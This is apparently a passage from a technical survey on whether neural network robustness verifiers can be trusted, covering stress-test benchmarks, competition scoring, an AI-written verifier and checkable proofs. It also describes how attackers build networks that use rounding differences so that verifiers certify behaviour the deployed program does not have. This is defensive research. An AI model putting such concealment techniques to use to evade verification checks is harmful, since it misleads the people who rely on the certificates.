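The risk is greater when the attacker also supplies the network, for example to a company that accepts any network that passes verification. Jia and Rinard obtained a false certificate even from CROWN this way. Before computing bounds, verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always active, whereas the deployed program runs those layers one at a time. Jia and Rinard built a network in which the merged calculation gave a later ReLU a maximum input of exactly zero. In the deployed program, rounding pushed that input slightly above zero. That ReLU's output was the rival class's score, which then exceeded the predicted class's constant score of 10⁻⁷ and changed the prediction.

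According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues designed a network in 2021 that causes numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, so that the verifier misses behaviour hidden in the network. When Szász and colleagues tried this network on several verifiers, MIPVerify and two others that use mixed-integer optimisation missed the hidden behaviour, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision version of β-CROWN detected it.

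Szász and colleagues' own attack exploits the difference between the real-number network and the deployed one. They took an MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either classifies as before or gives wrong answers. Running in PyTorch on a graphics card, one network modified this way classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% one at a time.

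They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed both a switch that depended on whether the deployed program used single or double precision and one that depended on a rare order of addition. The rare order did not occur in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried, which makes that attack a theoretical possibility. The precision attack worked as designed, and changing precision is a common way to make a network run faster.

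The verifiers' certificates for these networks can still be mathematically true, since the switch stays off in exact arithmetic, but the user is wrong to apply them to a program that computes a different function.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

Wrong certificates can also come from programming errors, which are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, introduce VeriStress-GT, a collection of methods for building test cases whose answers are known in advance. They ran five verifiers on 225 robust cases, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

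One of the constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that are unstable individually but can never both be inactive. A small version has one input x between −1 and 1 and the ReLU inputs

a₁ = 0.1 + x, a₂ = 0.1 − x.

a₁ and a₂ each range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both ReLUs are unstable. But a₁ + a₂ is always 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. The pair's score r is the larger of the two ReLU outputs, which is 0.1 + |x| and so at least 0.1. IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately, so it doesn't rule out both outputs being 0 and gives a lower bound of 0 on r.

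With several pairs, the correct class receives the lowest of the pair scores and every rival receives 0, so the margin is still at least 0.1, but the bounds get worse. For two such pairs with separate inputs and scores r₁ and r₂, the network computes the smaller score as r₁ − max(r₁ − r₂, 0), which needs another unstable ReLU with an input between −1 and 1. When r₁ and r₂ are both 0.1, the triangle relaxation allows this ReLU to output 0.5, although its true output is 0. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

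The benchmark has 14 networks of this type, with 100 inputs and between 2 and 128 pairs. The table shows how many each verifier certified, followed by its results on all 225 cases.

| Verifier | Paired-ReLU cases certified (of 14) | All cases certified (of 225) | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
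| NeuralSAT | 6 | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 2 | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 0 | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

PyRAT may do well on the paired ReLUs because it uses zonotopes, which record that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same input. nnenum could not process these networks.

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small constraint violations that a solver accepts. Another of their constructions makes such errors likely by using a mixed-integer program to find a network's exact radius, the size of the smallest input change at which another class ties for the highest score, and then setting ε just below it. At 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers reported that the network was not robust.

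Some of the known answers are less reliable than others. Mixed-integer solvers normally use floating point, so the radius they compute also has some error. For 22 cases with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a decision boundary inside the region from 50 random starting points and kept the case if they found none. A failed search does not prove that the region contains no boundary.

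Since all 225 cases were meant to be robust, they could expose false reports of counterexamples but not false certificates. Troxell and colleagues found a false certificate from a popular verifier, which they do not name, when they separately tested networks at radii above the exact one. To certify an image of a 3, a verifier must rule out a counterexample for each rival digit. This one checked the rivals in turn but returned only the result for the last. If it found a counterexample in which "8" won and then found none for "9", it reported that the image was robust. The fault appeared only when the verifier used a particular mixed-integer routine. The developers have since corrected it, and the verifier now issues a certificate only after ruling out every rival.

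### How the competition judges answers

Most instances in the 2026 verification competition have no known correct answer, so the competition relies on counterexamples, which anyone can check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance enlarges the region, so one program could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a point just outside the original region.

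The new rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore the outputs the verifier reported. If the resulting scores violate the property, the counterexample is correct and refutes any other verifier's claim to have proved the property. If the scores miss a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but its answer does not count against the others. This avoids penalising a verifier whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of ONNX Runtime.

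The competition counts a false proof as incorrect only if some participant finds a valid counterexample, so the number of incorrect proofs it records is a lower limit on the true number. Some benchmarks can reveal almost no incorrect proofs, because their designers removed nearly all the cases in which an attack succeeds. The ViT benchmark's designers warn about this.

SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, acknowledges that these reports are unsound, but the tool still earned points for 204 reported proofs.

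Agate came last with a score of 0, despite reporting 254 proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug made it output invalid counterexamples, which contributed to the poor result. Each invalid counterexample carries a penalty of 150 points, enough to cancel 15 correct proofs, so 17 invalid counterexamples would outweigh all 254 proofs before the organisers rescale the scores. The bug affected the reporting of counterexamples and is not evidence that Agate's proofs were wrong.

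Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier, and half of the networks have a counterexample by design. SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent rarely finds. The two benchmarks together make up just under 5% of the regular track.

### Vibecheck and the evidence behind a certificate

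The runner-up, Vibecheck, raises an unusual question of trust. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they wrote it mainly by giving instructions to an AI model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, optimised linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that they think may be new. They also worked on nnenum, an older verifier. It came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics card and entered only half of the regular benchmarks.

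The organisers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the program. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is indirect. Vibecheck and the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided at least 2,899 of the same instances, and both scored more than 94% of the possible points. Refuted answers are penalised so heavily that neither program could have scored this high with many of them. But the programs use similar methods, and both use the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, so they could share an error.

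Tests with known answers give more independent evidence, but many are needed. A verifier that gives no false certificates on SAT ReLU's 50 networks with counterexamples could still, at 95% confidence, give them on up to 6% of similar problems. It might do worse on other kinds of problems. The fault that Troxell and colleagues found required several conditions at once, and a large test set can easily miss such a combination.

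Vibecheck was written by AI, which is a reason to test it thoroughly. Widely used verifiers written by people have also issued false certificates, so human authorship is not a good reason to trust them. A proof that someone else can check would justify trusting a particular certificate.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to verify a slightly larger region than needed, such as ε = 0.1 when claiming robustness at ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because an unsound solver's error may exceed the extra 0.00001.

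Outward rounding gives a guarantee for the real-number network, but it takes a little more computation and makes the bounds slightly looser. To extend the guarantee to the deployed program, the user can fix the order and precision of every operation and have the verifier follow them exactly. This makes the program somewhat slower, and the user must verify the network again after changing the hardware or library.

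Alternatively, the verifier can allow for every order of addition. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a sum of n terms, whatever the order, to roughly n times the relative rounding error of one operation times the sum of the terms' absolute values. In single precision, the limit is about 0.006 for 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100. Adding this allowance at every neuron would loosen the bounds considerably in a deep network. The limit also does not apply directly to algorithms such as Winograd's, which do more than reorder the sum.

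Exact arithmetic would remove rounding. Some solvers use exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they are fast enough for neural networks, and the deployed network would have to use exact arithmetic too.

Quantisation is more practical. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every neuron's output is a multiple of another, each product is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. A program can then round each sum to the nearest such multiple and recover the exact value, whatever the order of addition, provided the accumulated error is less than half the gap between multiples. However, the designer must train a network that works well with coarse values, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

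None of these measures protects against bugs. Developers can check for those by running known-answer tests after every change to the code. ACT, another competition entrant, also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds. A result outside the bounds proves that there is a fault, but the bounds may be wrong even if every sampled result lies within them.

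As a stronger safeguard, the verifier can write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. The two-input network from earlier sections shows what such a proof contains. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, its ReLU inputs are a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Branch and bound certified this network with three cases.

| Case | Inequalities to add | Resulting limit |
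|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + 1, ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region, that the multipliers are not negative, and that the inequalities add up to the stated limit. It also needs a proof that a₂ lies between −2 and 2, because the first case uses the triangle's upper edge. A short program can do all this with exact fractions, using only addition, multiplication and comparison. The verifier can then be arbitrarily complicated, and it does not matter who or what wrote it. If a bug makes the verifier skip a rival class, the checker rejects the proof as incomplete.

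The main drawback of these proofs is their size. A difficult image may need thousands of cases, and a deep network also needs a proof for each bound on a hidden neuron. Gowal and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 network has 8,300 hidden neurons, so the proof for one image contains tens of millions of numbers if each bound needs thousands of multipliers. Another option is to prove once that the verifier's code is correct, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* does for a simpler method based on Lipschitz bounds. This avoids a separate proof for every image, but is much harder for a large program that changes often.

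Even a checked proof applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. If rounding can change each of the deployed program's scores by at most e, the proven margin must exceed 2e for the certificate to cover that program too. The two-input example has a proven margin of 0.5, far more than any plausible rounding error, but Jia and Rinard's dimmed images had margins close to zero.
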